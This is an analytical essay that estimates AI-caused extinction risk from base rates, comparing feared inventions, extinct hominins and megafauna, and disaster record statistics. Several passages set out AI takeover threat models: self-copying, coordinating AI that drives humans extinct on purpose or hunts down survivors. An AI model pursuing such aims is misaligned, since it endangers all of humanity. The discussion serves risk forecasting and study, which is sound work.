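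Even with an accurate list, a rule can almost always be right and still be useless. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* retells Alexander's story about a security guard in a building that robbers hardly ever enter. Whenever the guard checks a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. If he hears one noise a night and robbers come once in 15 years, he is right about 5,474 times out of 5,475, and he misses the only noise that mattered. Someone who calls every feared technology harmless could have a similar success rate without examining any of them. That success rate is still a reasonable starting point when the guard knows nothing else about a noise, but it should count for much less if he also hears breaking glass. People disagree about whether the arguments for AI risk are that kind of evidence.

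### A calculation from past inventions

Freitas-Groff used the history of feared inventions to estimate a probability of extinction. He picked the inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions that he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None had caused it. He represented his uncertainty about how often such inventions kill everyone with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with both parameters set to 0.5. Its average is 50 percent, with most of the weight near 0 and 100 percent.

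In general, a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each harmless invention adds 1 to *b*. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is therefore

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*) = 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction within 50 years of the next threatening invention in three ways. He got 0.61 percent when he counted every threatening invention separately, and 5.0 percent when he counted only distinct categories, so that an invention that merely replaced an older one did not count again. For the third estimate, 6.33 percent, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past inventions would have worried him. By the formula, these results correspond to about 81, 9 and 7 inventions.

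The second row of the table below uses his prior, the distribution assumed before looking at the evidence. The other rows apply the same formula to different priors, with Laplace's rule of succession in the first row.

| Prior | Average before any evidence | After 81 inventions | After 9 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.61% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
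| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.012% | 0.10% | 0.13% |

With seven inventions, the choice between two common priors for expressing ignorance decides whether the result is above or below 10 percent. Starting at 1 percent gives a far lower answer, mostly because of that starting assumption. The prior matters this much because extinction has never occurred. Freitas-Groff's estimate of how often potentially transformative inventions transformed the world was 17.8 percent. The prior mattered less there because some of those inventions had done so.

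He thinks his extinction figures are too high and treats them as a rough upper bound. They start from a 50 percent chance of extinction for each threatening invention, though few people would have put the risk from the first gunpowder that high. They also leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

Without assuming a prior, Freitas-Groff solved (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01 for *p*, the risk per invention at which humanity would have had only a 1 percent chance of surviving all *n*. That risk is 5.5 percent for the longest list, 40 percent for the categories and 49 percent for the shortest list. If the 81 inventions on the longest list really are separate trials, surviving them is strong evidence against a typical risk of 10 percent, but the other two lists hardly constrain the typical risk.

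The list of categories is probably the better choice, because successive versions of one weapon are not independent tests of whether weapons can cause extinction. But even a perfect list would not settle the original dispute, because the calculation treats all threatening inventions as alike, and people who argue from novelty deny that AI is like the others.

### What past killers had in common

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt agrees with the sceptics that being new cannot by itself raise a technology's risk far above the base rate, since many technologies have appeared and none has caused a disaster of the size he counts. But he distinguishes between technologies by asking which properties the deadliest past catastrophes shared and which new technologies have those properties.

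Besides the disasters on his list, he looked at what has driven other species extinct and sorted most of the causes into three groups. The first is events that begin on a regional or global scale, such as droughts and changes in climate. The second is organisms that copy themselves and whose victims have not adapted to them, such as new pathogens. The third is coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. A cause that kills a large share of humanity must either start out large or spread, which it can do through copying or coordination.

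A car cannot make more cars or organise them. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. Steinhardt also expects that developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas evolution prepared humans for groups of about 150. AI might cause political unrest by putting people out of work, and it might speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, though he notes that including this second risk could count it twice. In AI's favour, he lists the harmless record of other technologies and the help that AI could give against famine, climate change and poverty. He gives these points less weight because many technologies share them, while almost none can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate. Engineered pathogens and some kinds of nanotechnology also meet his test, so he did not design it to single out AI.

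This method is more informative than counting inventions or declaring AI incomparable, but it lacks one of the numbers needed to calculate a probability. Steinhardt looked for properties shared by things that had killed many people, but did not count the things with the same properties that had not killed many people. These include most new pathogens, which infect few people; computer viruses, which have copied themselves for decades; and large companies, which coordinate hundreds of thousands of employees. Without such a count, nobody can calculate how much each property raises the risk.

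The size of his adjustment is therefore a personal judgement. He starts with a 5 percent chance, based on past disasters, that an event will kill 10 percent of humanity within the next 25 years, and adds 10 percentage points for AI. Those 10 points, which he did not calculate, make up most of his total. The direct count of such events since antiquity would reduce the 5 percent to about 2 but leave the 10 points unchanged.

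Steinhardt's 10 percentage points are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, not for extinction. If AI disasters followed the 1/*r* rule he found for wars, plagues and famines, only a tenth of such catastrophes would kill everyone, and the 10 points would become 1. Someone who accepted his figure would have to believe that practically every such AI catastrophe would kill everyone to reach a double-digit estimate of extinction over the same 25 years. An AI that searched for survivors might well break the 1/*r* rule, but the ability to copy itself like a pathogen or coordinate like an army is not evidence that it would, because every pathogen and army so far has left most of humanity alive.

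## The case for comparing AI with the rise of a more capable species

Humans have survived every war and pandemic, but they have driven many other species extinct. Some people who estimate a double-digit percentage chance of extinction from AI therefore think the closest precedents are cases in which a species met a more capable one. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group in the 2023 project started from such cases, especially the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. One member expected advanced AI to shape the planet according to its own aims, much as humans now shape most of the planet's surface more than other mammals do.

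The base rate of extinction is much higher if AI is compared with a more intelligent species than if it is compared with past inventions. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander writes that a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one a dozen or so times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, a base rate of about 100 percent. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for an outcome that has occurred in all *n* trials, so a dozen successions imply 13/14, or 93 percent. After a hundred harmless inventions, the same rule gives about a 1 percent chance that the next one will be harmful. Alexander brought up the successions to show that anyone who cites a base rate must defend the choice of cases.

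Zach Freitas-Groff gave more weight to the base rates from intelligent species than to any others he collected. He writes that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. If that is true of every intelligent agent, it should have been true of early humans, so what happened to the species around them is a test of the argument.

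### Extinct relatives of modern humans

Hominins are members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. At least five kinds other than *Homo sapiens* lived within the last 120,000 years, and all of them are now extinct.

| Hominin | Latest evidence | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals (Europe, western Asia, Siberia) | 41,000–39,000 years ago, or as late as 34,000 | 5,000–150,000 |
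| Denisovans (Asia) | 48,000–32,000 years ago | unknown, with low genetic diversity |
| *Homo floresiensis* (Flores, Indonesia) | bones 60,000 years old, tools 50,000 | unknown |
| *Homo luzonensis* (Luzon, Philippines) | at least 50,000 years ago | unknown |
| *Homo erectus* (last known in Java) | 117,000–108,000 years ago | unknown |

Sources differ on when the Neanderthals disappeared and how many there were. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, date their end to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago and put the population at a few thousand. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups in southern Spain 37,000 years ago and puts the effective end at 34,000 years ago. The population estimates in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) range from 5,000 to 150,000.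 Even the highest is less than one fifty-thousandth of today's human population. The lowest matches the threshold in the 2022 tournament, which defined human extinction as a population below 5,000.

Much less is known about the others. Huan Xia and colleagues (2024) dated a Denisovan rib from a cave on the Tibetan Plateau. Thomas Sutikna and colleagues (2016) dated bones and tools of *Homo floresiensis* from a single cave. Florent Détroit and colleagues (2019) described *Homo luzonensis* from the teeth and bones of at least three individuals. Researchers can tell from such finds that a species was still alive at a certain date, but not when its last member died or how many there had been.

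*Homo erectus* is a poor example of displacement by modern humans. Yan Rizal and colleagues (2020) dated its last known fossils in Java to tens of thousands of years before the earliest firm evidence of *Homo sapiens* in the region. The dates for *Homo luzonensis* are minimum ages, so that species may also have disappeared before modern humans arrived. Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* disappeared at roughly the time modern humans were spreading through their territories, which suggests a connection but doesn't show what it was.

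Alexander's longer chain of successions is weaker evidence. Fred Spoor and colleagues (2007) concluded from Kenyan fossils that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years, so the newer species did not quickly wipe out the older one. At other steps, one population may have gradually changed into the next rather than dying out. Jacob Steinhardt gives this problem in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* as one reason he concentrates on recent extinctions of other animals.

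The rate was also bound to be 100 percent, whatever caused the extinctions, because only one hominin species is still alive. Steinhardt gives a background rate of about one extinction per species per million years. At that rate, a species has an e^(−*t*) chance of lasting *t* million years, so a hominin species that lived two million years ago would have had only a 14 percent chance of surviving until now, even if a more intelligent species had never appeared.

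The recent losses are harder to explain as ordinary turnover of species. Suppose that Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* were all alive 100,000 years ago. At the background rate, each had about a 10 percent chance of dying out since then, and the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 12,000 if their fates were independent. They were not fully independent, because the same changes in climate affected them all, but the background rate still probably doesn't account for the loss of four close relatives in so short a time.

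### How the Neanderthals disappeared

Only the Neanderthals left enough bones, tools and DNA for researchers to study their disappearance in detail. Amadei and colleagues sort the explanations into four groups, more than one of which could be right: small and isolated populations, climate and disease, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding.

A small population can die out without any rival, because people have trouble finding unrelated partners, harmful mutations accumulate, and a few years with too few births can end the group. Two genetic studies from 2026 differ on how badly off the last Neanderthals were. One of them, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, covers 27 individuals from present-day Belgium and France and reports no significant increase in harmful mutations shortly before the end, unlike in some other dying species. Two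 of its three comparisons of harmful mutations came fairly close to the usual threshold for significance, so the study could have missed a modest difference. According to Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, there was almost no mating even between first cousins. Benjamin Peter, who worked on the study, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out", although it died out soon afterwards.

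The second study, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, covers a larger area and finds more signs of decline. It uses mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers to children. About 65,000 years ago, one maternal line replaced nearly all the others in Europe. The effective population size, or the number of breeding individuals that would account for the observed genetic diversity, fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 3,000 years later. Cosimo Posth, the senior author, said in Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* that low diversity would have left Neanderthals less able to survive changes in climate, but that he did not think their extinction had a single cause. The two studies are compatible if groups in Belgium and France stayed well connected while the species as a whole shrank. Together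 they make it unlikely that inbreeding alone explains the extinction.

Climate has a similar weakness as an explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* describes a dispute over whether Neanderthals in Spain and Portugal died out around a severe cold phase about 48,000 years ago or lasted until another one some 9,000 years later. Both sides think climate played a decisive part in reducing their numbers. But *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that the Neanderthal population fell while the area of suitable territory held steady or grew. It suggests that groups had become isolated from one another in places that were getting worse, and that modern humans may have kept them out of better ones. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* summarises a computer model of Ice Age Europe in which climate rarely wiped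 out the Neanderthals unless the incoming *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

Modern humans could have outcompeted Neanderthals without massacring them, and the 2025 climate study notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation. If two groups hunt the same animals in the same place, the one that raises slightly more children can slowly crowd out the other. A Neanderthal population of 50,000 would disappear within 5,000 years if it shrank by only about 0.2 percent a year. The climate study draws on an ecological principle that two species with the same way of life cannot coexist indefinitely in a uniform environment. Freitas-Groff thinks that principle has little empirical support, and real environments are seldom uniform. Competition still seems likely to have played some role, because Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages but did not last long after modern humans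 settled in Europe.

Absorption would change the meaning of the case. Amadei and colleagues model small Neanderthal groups that repeatedly receive a few newcomers from a much larger population of modern humans. Neither kind has an advantage in survival or fertility. In simplified form, if newcomers make up a share *m* of the breeding adults each time, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left after *n* rounds is

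(1 − *m*)^*n*.

With *m* at 20 percent and one round every thousand years, about 1 percent would remain after 20,000 years. In the full model, replacement is almost complete after 10,000 to 30,000 years.

That is much longer than the few thousand years when both groups lived in Europe, so the model depends on earlier contact. Amadei and colleagues cite genetic evidence of interbreeding as far back as 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. But the late Neanderthals from Belgium and France show no trace of recent modern human ancestors, according to Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic*, a Romanian report on the same 27 individuals. Interbreeding certainly happened, since most people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA, but it probably doesn't explain why this population disappeared.

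To the extent that *Homo sapiens* absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding, their disappearance is not a precedent for extinction as forecasters use the word, and it would not belong on the list of species that a more capable one destroyed. A species can vanish this way with no extra deaths, and its members can still have surviving descendants. The case is not a reassuring precedent for AI either, because people and AI systems cannot have children together.

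The analogy also assumes that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals, which is uncertain. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and may have made art. The proposed advantages of *Homo sapiens* include better cognitive abilities, better hunting methods, a broader diet and larger social networks, but greater numbers alone might have been enough to displace the Neanderthals. If so, their fate is evidence about the danger of being outnumbered. AI systems might one day outnumber people, since they can copy themselves, but that is a different argument from one about intelligence.

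### Claims that human ancestors nearly died out

Some researchers believe that the ancestors of living people were once about as few as the Neanderthals. A collapse to that level would have been far worse, as a share of the population, than anything in recorded history.

The better-known claim is about Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Steinhardt's analysis mentions a 97 percent fall in the human population at about that time, possibly because of the eruption. The anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued in 1998 that ash and sulphur had cooled the planet and left perhaps fewer than 10,000 people alive. Later evidence from Africa, where most people lived, does not fit his account well. Christine Lane and colleagues (2013) found Toba's ash in the sediments of Lake Malawi but no sign of marked cooling in the same layer. Eugene Smith and colleagues (2018) found that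 people on the South African coast kept living at their sites through the eruption and its aftermath.

Genetic evidence also offers the claim little support. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025) concludes that the effective population in southern Africa was large for several hundred thousand years, reaching about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago. Such reconstructions do not show short events clearly, so they cannot rule out a brief crash followed by a quick recovery. People outside Africa have low genetic diversity, but a simpler explanation is that they descend from the small groups that left.

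The second claim is about a much earlier and longer decline. Wangjie Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that the ancestral population fell by about 98.7 percent some 930,000 years ago. It then supposedly stayed at about 1,280 breeding individuals for 117,000 years. They counted how many genetic variants were rare and how many were common in the sample, then searched for the population history that best explained the pattern.

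Different histories can produce nearly the same pattern, and other geneticists soon disputed the result. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula (2025) argued that a history without the severe bottleneck fits the data better. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song (2025) concluded that the bottleneck is probably a statistical artefact. Even if Hu's group is right, the 98.7 percent figure does not measure the share of people who died, because the method cannot distinguish a catastrophe from many generations with too few births.

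If the early bottleneck was real, a population of little more than a thousand breeding adults survived for over 100,000 years. That would make it less likely that small numbers alone caused the Neanderthals' extinction, and would give more weight to the arrival of a rival. Neither this bottleneck nor the loss attributed to Toba is well enough established to replace the Black Death as the largest known loss.

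### Large mammals and all species

Humans have encountered far more species than the few other hominins, and the shares that died out give a broader base rate. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) counted the losses among mammals heavier than 44 kilograms toward the end of the last ice age. Roughly 88 percent of the genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared in Australia, 83 percent in South America and 72 percent in North America, compared with about 36 percent in Eurasia and 18 percent in Africa.

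Humans were not responsible for all of these losses. Steinhardt follows a review by Paul Koch and Barnosky (2006), who attribute the extinctions in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to humans. They think humans were the main cause in North America, where a changing climate made matters worse. They attribute most of the extinctions in Eurasia to climate. African animals coped best, perhaps because they had evolved alongside hominins for hundreds of thousands of years or more.

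Smaller animals did much better. Steinhardt writes that about 34 percent of all mammals died out in this period, but Freitas-Groff gives nearly the same figure for only large and medium-sized mammals. Freitas-Groff's description is more plausible, since most small mammals survived. Steinhardt estimates that a few percent of all species died out over the past 500 years. That is ten times the expected background rate, but a randomly chosen species was still very likely to survive.

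Freitas-Groff's figures depend heavily on the choice of animals. The first column of numbers below gives the share that humans have driven extinct, or will on current trends. He gets the other two columns by dividing that share by the number of living great apes or primates, reasoning that these animals are intelligent too and that, as far as he knows, only humans have driven other species extinct.

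| Animals counted | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of very large animals | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Species of very large animals | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, because they bring new abilities to places that are not ready for them. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters did not raise it. His range therefore runs from 0 to 67 percent. His summary gives a weighted average of 6.69 percent for extinction within 50 years, but a later passage gives 8.24 percent for the same measure.

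The 6.69 percent average mostly reflects how much weight Freitas-Groff gave to very different comparisons. Counting only humans and only very large animals gives a starting point of 50 percent or more. Counting all mammals gives 16 percent, which would still support a double-digit estimate. Counting all species, or using the averages for primates, gives a few percent or far less.

Dividing by the number of primates makes sense only if AI might end up just somewhat more intelligent than humans. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Evidently, greater intelligence alone isn't enough to give one species control over another. But people with high estimates expect AI to surpass humans in planning, technology and coordination, the abilities that set humans apart from chimpanzees. On that assumption,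 the column for humans alone applies, and the remaining choice is between large mammals and mammals or species in general.

Humans resemble the large mammals in some ways. An adult weighs more than 44 kilograms, women usually have one child at a time, and children take many years to grow up. Slow breeding was a major reason large animals died out, because even a modest number of extra deaths each year could push total deaths above births.

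In other ways humans are more like rats, since humans number 8 billion, live on every continent and eat almost anything. A sceptic in the 2023 project compared them with cockroaches, which people kill at home but have never tried to hunt down everywhere. Hunters preferred large animals because they provided more meat, and there is no reason to expect AI to have such a preference. Widespread and adaptable species seem a better comparison for sudden killing. Slow breeding would matter more in a long decline in which machines took over the land and energy that people need, and the record of large mammals would then be harder to dismiss.

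### How far the comparison holds

Most of these losses took thousands of years, while the AI estimates usually end in 2100. The human population would have to shrink by almost 18 percent every year to fall from 8 billion to 5,000 by then, about 80 times the rate at which the illustrative Neanderthal population shrank. A competitor that crowded people out by raising slightly more offspring would take far too long, so a forecast of extinction this century needs a faster mechanism than most of the biological cases involved.

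Freitas-Groff tries to account for AI's speed by measuring time in computations. He estimates how much computing all human brains had done by the time the large animals died out, and asks how soon AI systems could do as much. He gives equal weight to two possibilities: either AI drives other species extinct as slowly as humans did, so that practically nothing happens within 50 years, or it compresses the whole process into that time. Nearly all the risk in his 50-year figure comes from the second possibility. But faster thinking would not speed everything up in proportion, since factories take time to build and AI would still have to find people to kill them.

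Another difference is that humans are creating AI, whereas mammoths did not create humans. AI companies choose how to train their systems, can test them before release and can decide not to build them. Freitas-Groff thinks this is one reason the biological figures may be too high. But he leans slightly toward thinking they are too low, because AI might become far more capable in absolute terms than early humans were and might improve itself.

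The contrast between Africa and Australia suggests that being AI's makers would help people most if AI improves gradually. African animals first met hominins when hominins were still poor hunters, and had time to adapt as the hunters improved. If AI improves in small steps, people may be able to learn from each system's failures before a more dangerous one exists. A sudden jump in ability would put people closer to the position of Australian animals, which first met humans who were already skilled hunters. People can change their defences within months, while animals needed thousands of generations, but AI systems also change much faster than hunters did.

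Steinhardt explains that predators rarely exterminate their prey because they usually starve when it becomes scarce, which lets the prey recover. Humans escaped this limit because they could eat something else. The comparison with AI therefore also depends on whether the AI needs people. An AI that needed them to run its power stations would be like a predator with only one kind of prey, while one with its own robots would be more like human hunters.

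The animal cases also support unintended extinction better than intentional extinction. Hunters killed mammoths on purpose, but they did not set out to exterminate the species, and the largest cause of extinctions today is habitat destruction. The closest parallel would be an AI that used up what humans need while pursuing something else. The concerned group, however, put most of its estimate on intentional extinction, which has few precedents among animals. Its median probabilities by 2100 were 12 percent for extinction that AI caused intentionally and 3 percent for extinction that neither humans nor AI intended.

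One concerned participant lowered their probability of an existential catastrophe from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning more about past extinctions, a reduction in the odds of a little under 30 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the evidence in one place as the extinction of other human species and in another as the extinction of non-human species after humans arose. They removed the participant's link to protect confidentiality, so readers cannot check which description is correct.

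## How often the worst disaster so far is exceeded

Forecasters who reject the comparison with extinct species can still argue from human death tolls. The simplest such argument, the ceiling version, is that the next disaster will leave most people alive because the worst known one left at least seven in ten alive. Statisticians have studied this kind of inference mainly for floods, temperatures and sports results. They define a record as an observation larger than all earlier ones in the same series. With a few assumptions, they can work out how often a new record occurs and by how much it tends to exceed the old one.

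### The Lucretius problem

The best-known criticism of the ceiling version comes from Nassim Taleb, who studied the death tolls of wars and epidemics with Pasquale Cirillo. In a passage of his book *Antifragile* (2012) that Farnam Street reproduces, he describes risk managers who use the worst recession or war so far as an estimate of the worst that can happen. They overlook that each of these events, when it happened, "exceeded the worst [known] case at the time". Managers using the same method a year earlier would have ruled that event out. Value Investing World's *From Nassim Taleb in Antifragile* (2020) includes his example of scribes in ancient Egypt, who tracked the Nile's high-water mark and used it as their estimate of the worst future flood.

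Taleb calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who, he says, wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world to be equal to the tallest one he has seen. The original lines, in the sixth book of *On the Nature of Things*, don't mention a fool or a tall mountain. Lucretius writes that someone who has never seen a larger river thinks the one he knows is enormous, and that people imagine the largest thing they have seen of any kind, such as a tree or a man, to be immense. He was explaining the eruptions of Etna and wanted his readers to marvel less at its fires, which are small beside the universe, whereas Taleb uses the idea as a warning about forecasts.

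Taleb's warning is sound. Every record disaster was unprecedented when it occurred, so a lack of precedent doesn't make a worse one impossible. But this would be true even if the record were broken only once in a thousand years, and by a small margin each time. His point therefore refutes the version of the argument that treats the largest past death toll as a ceiling, but it doesn't show how soon a worse disaster will come or how much worse it will be.

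### The chance of a new record

Suppose that each year's worst disaster is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, and that no two years tie. In a series of *n* years, every year is equally likely to contain the largest value. The chance that the last year contains it, and so sets a record, is

P(year *n* is a record) = 1/*n*.

*Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the result from this symmetry. Whether a value is a record depends only on its rank, so the rule is the same for any shape of distribution, whether its tails are thin or heavy. According to *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021), Chandler was the first to study records in independent draws, and Rényi independently laid the foundations for a more theoretical treatment.

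Adding up the chances for each year gives the expected number of records in *n* years:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577.

Records soon become rare, but they never stop occurring. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, calculate that one should expect about 5.2 records in 100 years, 7.5 in 1,000 and 9.8 in 10,000, including the first year, which always counts as a record.

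A forecaster needs the chance that the worst of the next *m* years will beat the worst of the past *n*. The largest value in all *n* + *m* years is equally likely to fall in any of them, and *m* of them are in the future, so

P(new record in the next *m* years) = *m*/(*n* + *m*).

Multiplying the chances that each future year fails to set a record leads to the same answer. As *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) explains, a record in one year does not affect the chance of a record in another, so the chance of no record at all is

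*n*/(*n* + 1) × (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × … × (*n* + *m* − 1)/(*n* + *m*) = *n*/(*n* + *m*).

With 500 years of data and 74 years left until the end of 2100, the chance of a new record by then is 74/574, or 13 percent. With 2,000 years of data, it is 74/2,074, or 3.6 percent. Counting large disasters instead of years makes almost no difference, because their expected number grows in proportion to time. Bad years come in clusters, as in a long war, but this also makes little difference if they cluster in the future as they did in the past.

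*Frequency of record-breaking floods in the United States* (Vogel, Zafirakou-Koulouris and Matalas, 2001) tested the rule by comparing the number of record river floods with the number the theory predicts. According to Douglas and Vogel (2006), the average number was what one would expect if each year's floods were independent of other years', once the researchers allowed for neighbouring rivers often flooding together.

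It means little that nothing has surpassed the Black Death, because by the same rule this was likely even if much larger disasters are possible. The earliest entry in Jacob Steinhardt's list of fast disasters, Qin's wars of unification, began about 1,575 years before the plague. If the plague set a record, the chance that the record would still stand about 680 years later was 1,575/2,255, or 70 percent.

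### How much worse the next record would be

The size of the next record depends on the shape of the distribution. If the tail follows a power law with exponent α, a disaster that breaks the old record has probability *k*^(−α) of being at least *k* times as large, whatever the size of that record. The median new record is therefore 2^(1/α) times the old one, or twice as large when α = 1 and about one and a half times as large when α = 1.6.

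Records in sport usually fall by tiny amounts, so few people have an intuition for margins like these. Fischer and colleagues show that the typical margin between a new record and the old one shrinks over time if the distribution has an upper limit not far above the old record, stays constant if the tail is exponential, and grows if the tail is heavy. So in a heavy-tailed series, a long wait for the next record is no reason to expect a small margin.

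Suppose the worst disaster in the past 500 years killed 10 percent of humanity, which is close to the higher estimate for the Americas after 1492, counted as a single event. A disaster that killed everyone would be ten times as large. At α = 1.6, near the thin-tailed end of the range that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics, 2.5 percent of new records would be that large (10^(−1.6) = 0.025). At α = 1, the exponent in Steinhardt's 1/*r* rule, 10 percent would be. Multiplying these shares by the 13 percent chance of a new record by 2100 gives the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by then, which is 0.3 percent at α = 1.6 and 1.3 percent at α = 1.

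For the second example, suppose the worst disaster in 2,000 years killed 20 percent of humanity, as the higher estimates for the Black Death imply. Extinction would then be only five times as large as that disaster, but a disaster worse than the record would be much less likely.

| Worst disaster so far | α | Chance of a new record by 2100 | Chance that it reaches 100% | Combined chance | Combined chance with the limit built in |
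|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in 500 years | 1.6 | 13% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 10% in 500 years | 1 | 13% | 10% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% in 2,000 years | 1.6 | 3.6% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 20% in 2,000 years | 1 | 3.6% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

The combined chances are slightly too low because they include only the first disaster to break the record, and a later one before 2100 might be larger. Including later records raises the first two rows to 0.4 and 1.5 percent. The 1.5 percent figure matches the estimate from extending Steinhardt's rule to 100 percent, but it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. His rule already implies one disaster of 10 percent in 500 years, so the two calculations are nearly the same.

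The last column takes into account that no death toll can exceed 100 percent. This limit does not affect the chance of a new record, which depends only on ranks. It can greatly affect the chance of extinction, depending on how one treats the part of the power law beyond 100 percent. The combined chance in the fifth column counts every disaster in that part as killing everybody, which favors the argument that the risk is high.

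The last column instead applies the same exponents on Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale, where a loss of 100 percent is infinite. It gives the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive, out of 8 billion. On this scale, a loss of 10 percent is 0.105 and a loss of all but 5,000 people is 14.3. The disaster therefore has to be 136 times as large as the record instead of ten times, and the estimates fall by a factor of about 13 at α = 1 and about 60 at α = 1.6. The last column is closer to the truth than the other if the last survivors are harder to kill than the first victims. The sceptics' arguments about remote communities support this assumption, while the argument that an AI could hunt people down counts against it.

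Other reasonable inputs can change these results a lot but do not raise them to 10 percent. If only short disasters count, the worst since 1500 killed perhaps 4 percent of humanity, and the chance of extinction falls to 0.5 percent at α = 1 and 0.07 percent at α = 1.6. With a heavier tail of α = 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate for epidemics, the first example gives about 3 percent without the limit and 0.6 percent with it.

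### Floods and heat beyond the known maximum

Engineers and emergency planners have often relied on the worst event in their own data. In July 2021, tributaries of the Rhine in Germany, along with rivers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, carried up to four times as much water as in any earlier flood on record in the region. The floods killed almost 200 people. Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023), in *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, blame the lack of local experience for inadequate flood defences and a poor response. On the River Derwent in north-west England, the 2009 flood was 58 percent larger than the previous maximum, set in 2005, and a flood in 2015 was 11 percent larger than the one in 2009.

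Better planning for floods of a familiar size does not seem to help much against unprecedented ones. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts in the same area, on average 16 years apart. Most places had become less vulnerable after the first event. But when the second event was much more severe, it almost always did more damage, often because the water exceeded what the levees and reservoirs could hold. In two other cases, a somewhat more severe second event did less damage, which the researchers credit to better-organised risk management and heavy investment.

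Bertola and her colleagues looked for a better guide than a river's own largest past flood. They chose 510 floods since 2000 that were surprising by local standards. For each one, they found rivers elsewhere in Europe with a similar climate, catchment size and flood history, and drew a curve above the largest floods on those rivers up to the year before the surprising flood. The surprising flood stayed below the curve in 95.5 percent of cases. People could have used earlier floods in Romania and Bulgaria, for example, to anticipate what might happen on the Ahr in Germany.

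The success rate looks less impressive given how high the curve was. It was about twice as high as the actual flood on the Ahr, and fewer than a tenth of the floods came near it. Even so, people who had looked beyond their own river would seldom have underestimated the worst case. Humanity has no second planet for comparison, so a similar estimate has to use single regions or other species instead.

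The heat wave in western North America in June 2021 is a more extreme case. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hottest day reached 39.7 °C, averaged over the study region, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C. Portland beat its record by 5.0 °C, according to Carbon Brief, and the village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's old record.

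*Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* reports that widely used methods, applied to the region's temperatures up to 2020, give that summer's heat wave an infinite return period, meaning that such heat would never occur. Even after allowing for the warming of the climate, the estimated probability was zero or nearly zero. Vasco Grilo used the same branch of statistics to estimate the probability of extinction through war, and obtained exactly zero. The heat wave is a good reason not to take a zero from a fitted curve literally, though it does not show that his estimate is wrong.

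Philip and her colleagues give two possible explanations for the jump. The region may have had very bad luck, in which case they estimate that such heat occurs about once in 1,000 years in today's climate. Or unusual feedbacks may have amplified the heat, in which case the event did not belong to the "same population" as earlier heat waves. They assumed the first explanation and called for more research on the second. The disagreement about AI is similar in that one side treats an AI catastrophe as a possible extreme in a familiar series of disasters, while the other treats it as part of a different series.

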